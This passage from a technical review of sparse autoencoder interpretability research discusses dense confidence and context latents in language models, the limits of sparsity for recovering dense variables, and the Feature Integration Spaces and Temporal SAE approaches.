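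The confidence latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on the scores of individual words but make the activation vector longer. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the vector by its length. Suppose the part that favours particular words has length 3, and the part along these other directions, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the second part, it would be 1, and the model would be more confident. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling fixed.

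The context latents are harder to reconcile with a dictionary of fixed meanings. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Pushing the model along such a direction often steered its writing towards the topic from that text. A language model rated about 2% to 5% of the results unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The latents might represent an abstract property that nobody has recognised, or they may be temporary storage whose content depends on the context, in which case no single label would be correct.

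Sparsity can't pick out the right dense variables, because these are always present and an SAE can rebuild them equally well along many different axes in the same subspace, as with the momenta of a gas. Sun and colleagues accept that their latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own variables. This limit matters more if Bushnaq was right that good summary variables are dense. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

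### Dictionaries built for other shapes

An SAE's training objective can be changed to suit a different kind of structure. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) added terms for combinations of latents to an SAE for one language model. In the first version, these terms reduced the reconstruction error by about 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from ordinary weighted sums and only 4.5% from interactions between latents. This result provides little evidence that SAEs mainly lack interactions.

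A better-supported mismatch concerns the order of words. A standard SAE handles each token separately, and its penalty makes no allowance for what came before. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the latents $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ for successive tokens are independent:

$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

The SAE's sparsity penalty also assumes that the typical number of active concepts stays the same throughout a text. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the activations became more complex as a passage went on. The previous 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the next one, whereas 500 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12%. An SAE's latents can still be correlated over time, because the training data can outweigh the penalty's assumption. But the penalty does not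 reward the SAE for separating a lasting topic from the new information in a word.

Lubana and colleagues built a Temporal SAE that makes this separation. It predicts part of the current activation from earlier tokens and requires only the remainder to be sparse. It explained about as much variance as the best standard SAEs on stories, web text and code (73%, 79% and 75%), and was better at detecting the boundaries between events in a text.

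The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the activation's length but accounted for only 11% to 17% of its variance, so much of it is probably almost constant. The sparse part explained 64% to 66% of the variance, so most of the variation between tokens still suited a sparse code, even in a design that allowed for dense structure. However, a Temporal SAE doesn't determine which axes to use for the dense part, because many sets of axes would give the same prediction.
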